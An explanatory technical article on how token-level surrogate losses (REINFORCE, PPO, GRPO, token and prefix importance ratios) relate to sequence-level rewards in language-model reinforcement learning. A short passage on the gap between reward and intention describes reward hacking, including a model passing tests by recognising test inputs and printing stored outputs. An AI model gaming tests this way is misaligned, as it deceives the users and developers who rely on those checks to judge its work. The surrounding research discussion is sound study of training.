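# Token-level training objectives for sequence-level rewards in language-model reinforcement learning

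## Training a language model on one score per answer

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its behaviour and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it after a much longer stage of training on existing text, mainly to improve work such as mathematics and programming. The score usually applies to a complete answer, such as whether a solution is right or wrong. The loss, which training software differentiates to work out how to change the model, is a sum over the pieces of text, or tokens, in that answer. Researchers have spent much of 2025 and 2026 working out when these token-level updates raise the expected score of whole answers and when they raise some other quantity instead.

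### Tokens, policies and the expected reward

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one, appends it to the text and repeats. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here the policy $\pi_\theta$ is the language model, which gives a probability distribution over the next token, and $\theta$ denotes the model's weights, the numbers that training changes.

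The probability of a complete answer $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $y_{<t}$ means everything before token $t$. A three-token answer with token probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36. For long answers the product becomes tiny: a thousand tokens at 0.9 each give about $10^{-46}$. Training software therefore works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

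Suppose a language model is asked for the remainder when $7^{100}$ is divided by 5, which is 1. The model writes out its reasoning and puts its final answer in a box, and a short program compares the boxed answer with the stored solution. The reward $R(x,y)$ is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. This is a sequence-level reward, one score for the whole answer. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained on 4,096 maths problems with this kind of reward in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*. DeepSeek-AI used a similar reward for the reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and also rewarded the required format, but did not score the content of the reasoning.

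The aim of training is to raise the expected sequence-level reward:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is the set of prompts, and the expectation $\mathbb E$ averages over prompts and over the answers the model would write to them. If the reward is 0 or 1, $J$ is the probability that a newly sampled answer to a randomly chosen problem is right.

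### One training step

The reward comes from a program that compares two numbers, so nobody can differentiate it with respect to the model's weights. The usual way round this is REINFORCE, a method from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. It differentiates the log-probability of the answer and multiplies the result by the reward:

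$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(R(x,y)-b\big)\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

Moving the weights in the direction $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ makes token $y_t$ more likely at that point in the text. The baseline $b$ is a reference level of reward, and the advantage $R-b$ is how much better the answer scored than that level. Williams proved that when a single reward comes at the end of many steps, the average update follows the gradient of the expected reward.

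In a training step on the remainder problem, the model writes a group of 16 answers, the group size that both Zheng and colleagues and DeepSeek-AI chose. Suppose 4 are right. The mean reward is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of $+0.75$ and each wrong one $-0.25$. The software multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability by its answer's advantage, adds up the results for all the answers to all the problems in the batch, and moves the weights a small distance in the resulting direction. Then it samples new answers. If all 16 answers were right, or all were wrong, every advantage would be zero and the problem would contribute nothing to the update.

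Subtracting the group's mean reward makes the updates less noisy. Strictly, the baseline for an answer should not depend on that answer's own reward, and *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the leave-one-out mean, which is the mean reward of the other answers in the group. For a group of 16, subtracting the full mean gives exactly 15/16 of the leave-one-out advantage, so the step is slightly shorter but has the same direction.

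Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so the update makes a false start more likely if the answer is right, and makes sound steps less likely if a later arithmetic slip makes the answer wrong. Over many samples these errors tend to cancel, because sound steps appear more often in right answers, but this takes time. Williams described the method as "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times" and found it especially slow.

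Most algorithms treat each token as an action and each partial text as a state. Ahmadian and colleagues argued that it is more natural to treat the entire answer as one action, since no partial text earns a true reward of its own. For REINFORCE with one advantage per answer, both treatments give the same gradient, because the log-probability of the answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The choice matters when the answers come from a policy other than the one being trained.

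### Importance ratios and clipping

Generating long answers is expensive, and developers would like to make several updates from each batch. After the first update, though, the answers in the batch come from a policy that no longer exists. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, warned that repeating the plain policy-gradient step on the same data has little justification and often produces destructively large changes. Their alternative, PPO, rests on the importance ratio: the probability of a piece of text under the policy now in training, divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. For one token,

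$$r_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

A token that had probability 0.20 at sampling time and has 0.25 now has a ratio of 1.25. Weighting by the ratio gives more say to text that the new policy writes more often than the old one did. The product of the ratio and the advantage is a surrogate objective, a stand-in for the expected reward that can be computed from old answers. PPO maximises a clipped version of it, averaged over tokens:

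$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(r_t A_t,\;\operatorname{clip}(r_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big]$$

Clipping stops a token's gradient once the update has moved its ratio past a set limit. With $\varepsilon=0.2$ and a positive advantage, the token above is already past the limit of 1.2, so it gets no further upward gradient in this batch. If the advantage were negative, the gradient would still apply, because it would be lowering the ratio. Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and $-0.39$ with no clipping or other restraint.

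For the advantage $A_t$, PPO needs a second network that predicts the eventual reward from a partial answer. For a language model this network is typically about as large as the policy itself, and it has to learn from a score that arrives only at the last token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) removed it and introduced GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which takes the baseline from the group:

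$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big\{C_{i,t}-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big]\Big\}\Big]$$

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

$C_{i,t}$ is the clipped term from PPO (the minimum inside its square brackets) for token $t$ of answer $i$, with the answer's single advantage $A_i$ in place of $A_t$. $G$ is the number of answers in the group, 64 in the *DeepSeekMath* runs. The last term in the objective penalizes, with weight $\beta$, the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from a fixed reference model. Unlike REINFORCE, GRPO also divides by the length of each answer and by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the remainder example, dividing by the standard deviation turns the advantages of $+0.75$ and $-0.25$ into about $+1.73$ and $-0.58$.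 Both divisions can change which quantity the training raises.

GRPO uses a separate ratio for each token. In *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) compare this token ratio with two others: the prefix ratio, which is the product of the token ratios up to and including position $t$, and the whole-answer ratio, which is the product of all of them. The whole-answer ratio is the exact correction for a sequence-level reward, but it is very hard to use. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1 per cent more likely under the new policy, the whole-answer ratio is about 21,000, and if each is 1 per cent less likely, it is about 0.00004. A few answers can then dominate a batch while the rest have almost no effect. Token ratios are popular mainly because they stay near 1.

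### Why the answers rarely come from the policy in training

Training is on-policy when the policy being updated generated the answers, and off-policy when a different policy did. Some language-model training is nearly on-policy. *DeepSeekMath* made one update per round of sampling, and Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping affected less than 5 per cent of the loss in their PPO runs, which suggests that their policies were changing slowly. Large systems built for long reasoning have moved away from on-policy training in several ways.

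One reason the policy being trained differs from the policy that generated the answers is that each batch is used for several updates. For *DeepSeek-R1*, each round of sampling produced 8,192 answers, which the software split into 16 mini-batches with one update for each. By the last mini-batch, the policy had changed 15 times since generating the answers. Zheng and colleagues tested 2, 4 and 8 updates per batch.

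The probabilities used in sampling and training also differ before the first update, because developers use separate software for the two steps. An inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang generates text quickly, and a training engine such as Megatron or FSDP computes gradients. The engines run the same calculation on identical weights, but their low-level code differs, which changes the token probabilities slightly. This is called the training–inference mismatch. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the engines on one sentence from an 8-billion-parameter model, "The problem states that there exist real numbers". At most positions their probabilities are nearly equal, but at the word "that", the training engine's most likely token was a colon followed by a line break. In a run with a smaller model, the average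 difference was small, but for extreme tokens the log-probabilities differed by close to 1, a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

Asynchronous training widens the gap between the model that wrote an answer and the model being trained on it. Waiting for every answer to finish before updating leaves processors idle, which *GLM-5* (2026) describes as a severe problem for long agentic tasks. GLM-5 therefore runs generation and training at the same time, so the model keeps writing answers while its weights are updated elsewhere. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the delay that builds up while an answer is being written from the delay while it waits in a pool to be used for training.

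Developers limit this delay in different ways. *Motif 3* (2026) sent new weights to the inference engine without waiting for unfinished answers, and discarded any answer more than one update old. The system in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) may update the generating policy several times during a single answer, so that different versions of the model produce its beginning and end. The software records the version number for every token.

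PPO and GRPO, as their formulas stand, have a single old policy. Zheng and colleagues split it in two. They write $\mu_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$ for the rollout policy, which is the policy that generated the answers as the inference engine computes it, and keep $\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$ for the same weights in the training engine. The full token ratio then has two factors:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mu_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}=\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mu_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}}_{\text{training–inference mismatch}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}}_{\text{staleness}}$$

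Staleness is the change in the weights between generating an answer and learning from it. Making only one update per batch brings the staleness factor to 1 but doesn't change the mismatch between the training and inference engines. The ordinary PPO ratio uses the training engine's probabilities in both the numerator and the denominator, so it contains only the staleness factor.

### Two gaps: loss and reward, reward and intention

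Write $\mu$ for the rollout policy and $s_t$ for the prompt and the tokens before position $t$. The expected reward of the current policy, estimated from answers that $\mu$ generated, is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim\mu}\Big[\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(y_t\mid s_t)}\Big)R(x,y)\Big]$$

The token-level surrogate, without clipping or a baseline, is

$$J^{\text{token}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim\mu}\Big[\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(y_t\mid s_t)}\Big)R(x,y)\Big]$$

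The reward is given to the whole answer, but the surrogate loss is computed over tokens. $J$ contains a product of token ratios where the surrogate has a sum, so the two are different functions of the weights. Zheng and colleagues argue that the surrogate is a first-order approximation to $J$, reliable only while $\pi_\theta$ and $\mu$ stay close. Clipping, division by length and the other additions to the formula also raise the question of whether an update that improves the loss improves $J$.

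The reward can also differ from what its designers wanted. The remainder problem has only five possible answers, so a model that guesses has a decent chance of writing the correct answer, 1, and earning as much as a model that derived it. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that the designers did not intend. For example, if the task is to write a program and the reward is 1 for passing a fixed set of tests, a program can earn that reward by recognising the test inputs and printing stored outputs, without solving the task.

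The risk of reward hacking is greater when the score comes from another neural network trained to predict human preferences. DeepSeek-AI did not use these learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training. It did use them for general questions in the final training stage of *DeepSeek-R1*, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, for the same reason.

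Narrowing one gap does not narrow the other. A perfect gradient of $J$ would lead a model to the test-printing program more dependably than a poor one would. The two gaps also often have different symptoms. When the loss does not match the reward, the measured reward tends to stall or fall. In reward hacking, the reward typically rises while the quality of the work stays flat or declines. The symptoms are harder to tell apart when a run collapses, losing reward and ability suddenly or steadily. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* lists badly specified rewards and reward hacking among the possible causes of collapse, along with poor settings and numerical mismatch, so a falling reward curve alone does not show which gap caused it.

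## When the token-level gradient is exact and when it is a first-order approximation

The expected reward $J$ and the token-level surrogate $J^{\text{token}}$ are different functions of the weights, but an update uses only their gradients. These are identical when the answers are sampled from the policy being trained. When the answers come from another policy, the surrogate's gradient is an approximation, and its error depends on how much the two policies differ over a whole answer.

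### The on-policy gradient

For a single prompt $x$, the expected reward is a sum over every answer the model could write:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)$$

The reward of a particular answer does not depend on the weights, so a change in the weights affects $J$ only through the probabilities. The derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm. This turns the sum back into an average over answers that the policy itself writes:

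$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[R(x,y)\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

The last step holds because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Every step is an equality, so the sum over tokens equals the whole-answer gradient. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same two-step form for language models. A baseline that does not depend on the answer leaves the result exact. The probabilities of all answers add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so the baseline's contribution averages to zero.

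In a small example, the token-level gradient matches the exact one. Suppose a model writes two tokens, each "a" with probability $p$ and "b" otherwise, and the reward is 1 for "aa" and 0 for any other answer. The expected reward is $J=p^2$, and its slope is $2p$, which is 1 at $p=0.5$. In the token-level formula, only "aa" contributes, and it has probability 0.25. The slope of $\log p$ is $1/p=2$ for each of its two tokens, so the formula also gives a slope of $0.25\times(2+2)=1$.

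It may seem odd that giving every token the score of the whole answer can be exact. To see why it works, take $s_t$ as before, the prompt and the tokens up to position $t$ but not including it, and define

$$Q^{\pi}(s_t,y_t)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[R\mid s_t,\,y_t\big]$$

$Q$ is the average reward of answers that begin with $s_t$ and $y_t$ and are finished by the policy $\pi$. In the example, $Q$ is 0.5 when the first token is "a", because half of the continuations succeed. One sampled answer gives that token a credit of 0 or 1, and the average over many samples is 0.5. The whole-answer score is therefore a noisy but unbiased estimate of each token's $Q$. "Exact" describes the gradient averaged over samples, so the gradient from a real batch still contains sampling noise. Even an exact gradient guarantees improvement only for a small enough step.

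The derivation also requires the answers to come from exactly the distribution that the training engine differentiates. Zheng and colleagues call training on-policy when the inference and training engines use the same weights, regardless of numerical differences between them. By the derivation's stricter standard, a run that makes one update per batch is still slightly off-policy if the two engines compute different probabilities.

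### Equal gradients, unequal values

From here on, the token ratio has the rollout policy $\mu$ in its denominator:

$$r_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

The gradient of this ratio is $r_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$. When $\pi_\theta=\mu$, every ratio is 1, and the gradient of $J^{\text{token}}$ is the on-policy gradient above. The values do not agree, though. With every ratio equal to 1, the sum of the ratios is the number of tokens, so

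$$J^{\text{token}}\big|_{\pi=\mu}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\,|y|\,R(x,y)\,\big]$$

which is the average of reward times answer length. The two-token model has $J=0.25$ and $J^{\text{token}}=0.5$. For a model that solves half its problems and always writes 1,000 tokens, $J$ is 0.5 and $J^{\text{token}}$ is 500.

The factor $|y|$ looks like an incentive to write long answers, but it isn't one. By the time the software computes the gradient, the answers already exist, and changing the weights cannot change their length. Subtracting 1 from every ratio removes the offset:

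$$L'_\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[R(x,y)\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}(r_t-1)\Big]$$

This version is zero at $\pi=\mu$ and estimates the gain $J(\pi)-J(\mu)$. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that replacing $r_t-1$ with $r_t$ leaves the gradient unchanged. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives the offset when the loss has a baseline $b$. For answers of a fixed length $T$, the offset is $T\,(J(\mu)-b)$, which is zero if the baseline is the mean reward.

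With a mean-reward baseline and answers of equal length, the surrogate objective is zero at the start of each new batch, whether the model solves 10% of its problems or 90%. Its value therefore doesn't show how well the model performs, and developers have to track the reward separately.

### The first-order approximation off-policy

When $\mu$ and $\pi_\theta$ differ, the exact correction multiplies the reward by the whole-answer ratio $W=\prod_t r_t$. The gradients of the two objectives are then

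$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[R\sum_t W\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

$$\nabla_\theta J^{\text{token}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[R\sum_t r_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

The two gradients differ only in the weight on each token, which is $W$ in the first and $r_t$ in the second. *When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li and Fu, 2025) shows that the variance of $W$ can grow exponentially with the length of the answer.

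Zheng and colleagues justify the token weights by writing each ratio as $r_t=1+\delta_t$, where $\delta_t$ is small if the policies are close. For three tokens, the product expands to

$$(1+\delta_1)(1+\delta_2)(1+\delta_3)=1+(\delta_1+\delta_2+\delta_3)+(\delta_1\delta_2+\delta_1\delta_3+\delta_2\delta_3)+\delta_1\delta_2\delta_3$$

If each $\delta$ is 0.01, each single term is 0.01, each pair is 0.0001 and the triple is 0.000001. Dropping the pairs and everything smaller leaves, for an answer of any length,

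$$W\approx 1+\sum_t\delta_t$$

The constant 1 has zero gradient, and $\delta_t$ has the same gradient as $r_t$. Replacing $W$ with this sum in the expected reward therefore gives exactly the gradient of $J^{\text{token}}$. The surrogate is a first-order approximation because it keeps the terms with one $\delta$ and drops the products of two or more.

Suppose updates to the two-token model have raised the probability of "a" from 0.5 to 0.6 at both positions, while the answers still come from the old policy. The expected reward has risen from 0.25 to 0.36, a gain of 0.11. The surrogate estimates this gain from the old answers. A quarter of them are "aa", and both tokens have a ratio of $0.6/0.5=1.2$, so the estimate is $0.25\times(0.2+0.2)=0.10$. The remaining 0.01 is the one pair term, $0.25\times0.2\times0.2$, which the surrogate omits.

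In this example $J=p^2$, and the surrogate is its tangent line at $p=0.5$. At $p=0.6$ the line is 0.01 below the curve, an error of 9 per cent of the true gain. The line's slope is still 1 there, which is 17 per cent below the curve's slope of 1.2. The error in the estimated gain grows with the square of the policy change, but the error in the gradient grows in direct proportion to it, so the update can point in the wrong direction before the estimated gain becomes inaccurate. For a single answer, *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) bounds the gap between the two gradients by a factor $e^D-1$, where $D$ is the sum of the absolute log-ratios of the answer's tokens.

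### How mismatch and staleness add up

Write the mismatch factor of the token ratio as $1+m_t$ and the staleness factor as $1+u_t$. Multiplying them gives

$$\delta_t=m_t+u_t+m_tu_t\approx m_t+u_t$$

so to first order the two sources of error simply add.

The ordinary PPO ratio contains only the staleness factor, so clipping can miss a token whose full ratio exceeds the limit. For example, a token with a positive advantage, a mismatch factor of 1.2 and a staleness factor of 1.15 has a full ratio of 1.38. A clipping limit of 1.2 would not clip it, because PPO compares only the staleness factor with the limit. Mismatch can also offset staleness, as a mismatch factor of 0.87 would bring this token's full ratio to about 1.

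The two factors are harder to separate in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few selected sub-networks called experts. Zheng and colleagues explain that the two engines can select different experts for the same text even with identical weights, which increases the mismatch. An update can also change the selection, so a small change in the weights may cause a large change in a token's probability. Liu and colleagues judge the bias of token-level correction tolerable when it comes only from weight updates, because clipping can control those. When the mismatch is large and has several sources, including shifts between experts, they consider the bias intolerable and collapse more likely.

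### The exact remainder

The error can also be written down exactly, without assuming that the policies are close. For two tokens,

$$r_1r_2-1=(r_1-1)\,r_2+(r_2-1)$$

and repeating the same step for longer answers gives

$$W-1=\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}(r_t-1)\prod_{j>t}r_j$$

Each token's change now has one multiplier, the ratio of everything that came after it. Qi and colleagues use this identity to prove that

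$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)=L'_\mu(\pi)-\Delta(\mu,\pi)$$

$$\Delta(\mu,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[R\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}(r_t-1)\Big(1-\prod_{j>t}r_j\Big)\Big]$$

Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that the surrogate sets the ratio of the continuation to one. The last token has no continuation, so it adds nothing to the error, and for a one-token answer the surrogate gives the true gain however far apart the policies are. Earlier tokens have longer continuations, whose ratios can move further from one, so Mao and colleagues set stricter limits on policy change near the start of an answer.

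In the two-token example, the first token contributes $0.2\times(1-1.2)=-0.04$ for the answer "aa" and the second contributes nothing. Multiplying by the 0.25 chance of "aa" gives $\Delta=-0.01$. Because the formula subtracts $\Delta$, the true gain is $0.10+0.01=0.11$.

Averaging over continuations gives the remainder a more useful form:

$$\Delta(\mu,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\sum_t(r_t-1)\big(Q^{\mu}(s_t,y_t)-Q^{\pi}(s_t,y_t)\big)\Big]$$

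A token contributes to the error only if both the chance of writing it and the chance of succeeding after it have changed. The surrogate is too low when the new policy favours openings it has become better at finishing, as in the example, and too high when it favours openings it has become worse at finishing.

In the second case, the surrogate can rise while the true expected reward falls. Suppose the rewarded answer is "ab" and the old policy again chooses each token with probability 0.5. The new policy writes "a" first with probability 0.9, then "b" with probability 0.2. The two ratios are 1.8 and 0.4, so the surrogate rises by $0.25\times(0.8-0.6)=0.05$, while the true expected reward falls from 0.25 to 0.18. The gradient for this problem alone would not cause this change, since it raises the probability of both tokens, but updates for other problems can, because all problems share the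 same weights.

### What a token ratio leaves uncorrected

The whole-answer ratio has three parts from the point of view of one token:

$$W=\underbrace{\prod_{j<t}r_j}_{\text{prefix}}\;\times\;\underbrace{r_t}_{\text{token}}\;\times\;\underbrace{\prod_{j>t}r_j}_{\text{continuation}}$$

The surrogate keeps only the middle part. Averaging over the tokens before and after position $t$ shows the effect on the gradient:

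$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_t\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\pi,\;y_t\sim\pi}\big[Q^{\pi}(s_t,y_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\big]$$

$$\nabla_\theta J^{\text{token}}=\sum_t\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\mu,\;y_t\sim\pi}\big[Q^{\mu}(s_t,y_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\big]$$

The token ratio corrects only the choice of $y_t$. The rollout policy still generates both the prefix $s_t$ and the continuation that earned the reward in $Q^\mu$. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) makes the point about the prefix for agents, which act over many turns. The product of the token ratios within a turn corrects the distribution of the whole turn, while a separate token ratio corrects only the next token after a prefix from the rollout policy.

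In the earlier problem of finding the remainder when $7^{100}$ is divided by 5, one good approach is to notice that the remainders of successive powers of 7 repeat every four steps. Suppose the old policy opened this way in 30 per cent of its answers and the new policy does so in 60 per cent. The prefix error is that tokens after this opening have only half the influence on the update that they would have if the answers were sampled from the new policy. Suppose also that the old policy often made a mistake after this opening and the new policy rarely does. The continuation error is that the opening gets too little credit, because the rewards of the old answers reflect the old policy's mistakes.

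The prefix ratio, which also covers the tokens before position $t$, removes the first error. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) derives it as the correct weight for an off-policy gradient, and describes the token ratio as a relaxation that often works close to on-policy training but becomes less reliable as the data become more off-policy. Zhang and colleagues prove that the prefix ratio gives an unbiased gradient and has lower variance than the whole-answer ratio. They can omit the ratio for the tokens after position $t$ because, for any given prefix, it averages exactly 1 over answers from $\mu$, so it adds noise without correcting anything.

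The proof applies when each token has its own true advantage, which depends only on the text so far. In practice, Zhang and colleagues follow GRPO and give every token the score of the whole answer. That score also depends on the continuation, so weighting it by the continuation's ratio would change $Q^\mu$ to $Q^\pi$. Without that ratio, the prefix ratio corrects for the difference in how the two policies distribute prefixes but leaves $Q^\mu$ uncorrected.

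For the gain in expected reward, as opposed to the gradient, the prefix and the continuation are two ways of accounting for the same error. Li and colleagues give both forms. One is the remainder $\Delta$ above. The other starts from the advantage of a token under the old policy, $A^\mu(s_t,y_t)=Q^\mu(s_t,y_t)-\mathbb{E}_\mu[R\mid s_t]$, and averages it over the new policy's choice of token:

$$g_t(s_t)=\mathbb{E}_{y_t\sim\pi}\big[A^\mu(s_t,y_t)\big]$$

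The true gain is the sum of the $g_t$ averaged over prefixes from $\pi$, whereas the surrogate gain averages the same sum over prefixes from $\mu$.

In the original two-token example, where "aa" earns the reward, $g_1$ is 0.05 under either average because no tokens come before the first. At the second token, $g_2$ is 0.1 after "a" and 0 after "b". The old policy writes "a" first half the time, which adds 0.05 to the surrogate. The new policy does so 60 per cent of the time, which adds 0.06 to the true gain. The difference is the same 0.01 that the continuation formula assigned to the first token, so adding the two would count it twice.

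### How the error grows with length

Small errors in the token ratios can add up to a large error over a whole answer. The following table compares the exact product of the ratios with the first-order sum, and with that sum plus the terms for pairs of tokens, when every token ratio is 1.001.

| Tokens | Exact product | First-order sum | Sum with pairs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 1.105 | 1.1 | 1.105 |
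| 1,000 | 2.72 | 2 | 2.50 |
| 10,000 | about 21,900 | 11 | 61 |

At 100 tokens, the first-order sum captures 95 per cent of the change from 1. At 1,000 it captures 58 per cent, and at 10,000 almost none. For the approximation to hold, the total of the $\delta_t$ over the whole answer has to be small, and here it grows from 0.1 to 1 to 10. In the experiments of Zheng and colleagues, answers could be up to 32,768 tokens long. If all the ratios in an answer of that length differed from 1 in the same direction, each would have to be within about 0.000003 of 1 to keep the total at 0.1.

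Real answers are much less extreme than the table, because their ratios do not all lean the same way. The probabilities at each position add up to 1 under both policies, so raising the chance of some tokens means lowering the chance of others. For any prefix, the average of $r_t$ over tokens from $\mu$ is

$$\sum_v\mu(v\mid s_t)\,\frac{\pi(v\mid s_t)}{\mu(v\mid s_t)}=\sum_v\pi(v\mid s_t)=1$$

with $v$ running over the vocabulary. The average $\delta_t$ is therefore zero, and a typical answer from the rollout policy contains a mixture of ratios above and below 1. The cross terms shrink as well. The sum over all pairs is

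$$\sum_{i<j}\delta_i\delta_j=\tfrac12\Big[\Big(\sum_t\delta_t\Big)^2-\sum_t\delta_t^2\Big]$$

and the large first term in the bracket depends on the total after positive and negative values have cancelled.

If the log-ratios are independent and each has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, their sum after $t$ tokens has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt t$. Zhang and colleagues derive this rule and report that the spread grew with position in their training. If the ratios are typically 0.001 above or below 1, $\log W$ has a standard deviation of about 0.1 after 10,000 tokens, whereas $\log W$ itself would be 10 if every ratio were 1.001. Most whole-answer ratios then lie between roughly 0.8 and 1.2, and the pair terms usually come to about 0.01 or less instead of 50. If the ratios are ten times further from 1, the standard deviation is about 1, and the first-order sum is a poor guide to $W$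 because an ordinary answer can easily be two or three times more or less likely under the new policy.

Token ratios above and below 1 cancel only partially because they are not independent. If training has made a phrase more likely, each repetition of the phrase adds another ratio above 1. Reusing an answer makes this worse, because an update on a correct answer tends to raise the probabilities of its tokens together. On the next update with that answer, its ratios therefore tend to be above 1.

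The error in the expected reward depends on both the spread in $W$ and whether changes in probability are correlated with changes in the chance of success, so a large spread can still produce a small error. Worst-case bounds can be much larger than the typical error because they must allow for the most harmful pattern of changes.

### From Kakade and Langford to language models

The first-order argument is more than twenty years old. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that moves through states by choosing actions, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ for each step. For a language model, the state would be the text so far and the action the next token. They formed a new policy by following the current policy $\pi$ with probability $1-\alpha$ and a proposed policy $\pi'$ with probability $\alpha$, and showed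 that the change in expected reward is

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{A}+O(\alpha^2)$$

where $\mathbb{A}$ is the average advantage of the actions that $\pi'$ chooses in the states that $\pi$ visits. If $\mathbb A$ is positive, a small enough $\alpha$ guarantees an improvement. At $\alpha=1$, they warned, the new policy could be much worse. They also proved the exact version, in which the average runs over the states that the new policy visits, and called the difference a "measure mismatch". The prefix error in a language model is the same thing.

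Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the argument from mixtures of two policies to policies in general, including neural networks. Their surrogate, like the one for language models, uses the states that the old policy visits. It also includes the old policy's expected reward as a constant, so it matches the true objective in both value and gradient at the old policy. They noted that a small enough step that improves the surrogate also improves the true objective, but that this does not show how large a step is safe. TRPO therefore maximises the surrogate while keeping the new policy within a trust region, defined by a maximum KL divergence from the old one. PPO replaces this constraint with clipping, which takes less computation.

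In *Taylor Expansion Policy Optimization*, Tang, Valko and Munos (2020) later expanded the gain in expected reward in powers of $\delta$, grouping terms by how many factors $r_t-1$ each contains. They found that the terms with one factor are exactly the surrogate of Kakade and Langford and of TRPO. In effect, that surrogate corrects for the change of policy at one step of the sequence at a time. The second-order terms correct at two different steps, and so on until the series reaches the full importance ratio. In the two-token example, the first order gives 0.10 and the second order gives the remaining 0.01. Tang and colleagues reported that adding higher-order terms improved several distributed reinforcement-learning systems, but noted that each further order can add variance and that the full ratio has the most.

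The first-order approximation predates the 2025 account by Zheng and colleagues, which they present as a new formulation. Qi and colleagues credit the approximation to Kakade and Langford, to TRPO, and to Zheng and colleagues. One new element was the setting, which has a single reward for the whole answer, no discounting, and no second network to estimate the value of each token. Zheng and colleagues left out value networks because they had found reliable ones very hard to build. The older theory cannot be applied unchanged in this setting because its error bounds contain a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which becomes infinite without discounting. This is partly why Qi and colleagues derived their exact remainder for answers of finite length.

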